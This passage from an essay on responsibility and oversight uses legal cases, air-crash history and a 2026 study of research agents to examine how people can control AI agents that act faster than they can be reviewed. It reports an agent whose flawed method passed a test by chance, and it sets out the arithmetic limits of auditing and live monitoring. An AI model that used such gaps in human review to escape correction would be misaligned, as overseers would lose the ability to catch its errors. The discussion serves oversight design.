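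The same test applies to less dramatic jobs. Suppose an official has to approve 300 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. A proper check takes ten minutes, so she can check only 48. If one of the other 252 contains an error, her employer is responsible for it, because no official could have checked them all in that time. But if she signs a statement that she checked all 300, she is responsible for the false statement. She owes her employer and the public the truth about how many she checked, though a junior employee who would lose her job for telling it deserves much less blame than the person who set the quota.

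Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off between explanation and responsibility. When a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, a record of the exchange helps explain the result, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused any harm. They call the trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. An investigator with a full record can often rerun the program with a different human answer and see whether the result changes.

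One proposal for cases where nobody can separate the causes of an injury is to learn from British lawsuits over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some workers had breathed asbestos at several firms, and nobody could prove which exposure was fatal. In 2006 the House of Lords made each firm pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed the rule so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the firms, which could then pursue the others. Parliament's version may suit AI better, because a developer and a hospital have no measure like years of exposure for dividing blame, and an injured patient shouldn't have to wait while they argue.

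People blamed both the controller and his employer for the Überlingen collision. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. But the German investigators listed as a cause that the air-traffic company had for years tolerated leaving workstations unstaffed at night. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers of negligent homicide.

### Agents that act faster than people can review

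Software agents make it harder to give an overseer real control, because they carry out long series of actions rather than offering one recommendation. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well such agents do ordinary research tasks. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent makes a plan and executes it using other software. The agent can make an error at each step, and the result may still look correct.

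In one test, an agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. The agent passed only because that fly happened to be typical, which put the answer within the permitted margin. The scientists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

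Passi and Singh distinguish three ways to oversee an agent:

- *Auditing* means reviewing its work afterwards. This can take longer than doing the task. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a geography question about presidents' birthplaces. Reading that would take about half an hour.
- *Monitoring* means watching while it works. The reviewer has to understand just as much, but before the next action makes the mistake harder to undo.
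- *Steering* means setting instructions and limits beforehand, such as which files the agent may change. Too little guidance leaves the agent to guess, while too much means that the user has practically done the job herself.

Their evidence comes mostly from one laboratory, which reviewed the agents' work after each run rather than watching it live, so the evidence is stronger on auditing than on monitoring. But arithmetic supports their doubts about monitoring. If an agent acts every two seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to assess an action, she can assess one in 15. If the agent asks for approval only before important actions, and these make up 5 per cent of all actions, a request arrives every 40 seconds on average, so she can just about keep up with one agent but not with two.

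Builders often supply a pause button or an approval prompt, but Passi and Singh object that neither is much help to a user who can't tell when to intervene. They recommend that builders let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Organisations that use agents should decide in advance who may stop one, withdraw its passwords or make it redo the work, and give those people paid time for the task. They also defend *friction*, deliberate delays that let a person inspect the work, although companies sell agents largely on the promise of removing delays.

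When an agent should have to wait for a person's approval depends on some of the same facts that separated Petrov's case from the Tupolev's. An agent analysing a copy of the laboratory's data can safely work at full speed, because a scientist can check the method afterwards and throw away a bad result. But it should have to wait for her approval, however long she takes, before it overwrites the only original, sends an order to a supplier or publishes anything. Agents that share files also need a common rule about which of them may change what, since each could follow its own user's instructions perfectly and still destroy another's work.
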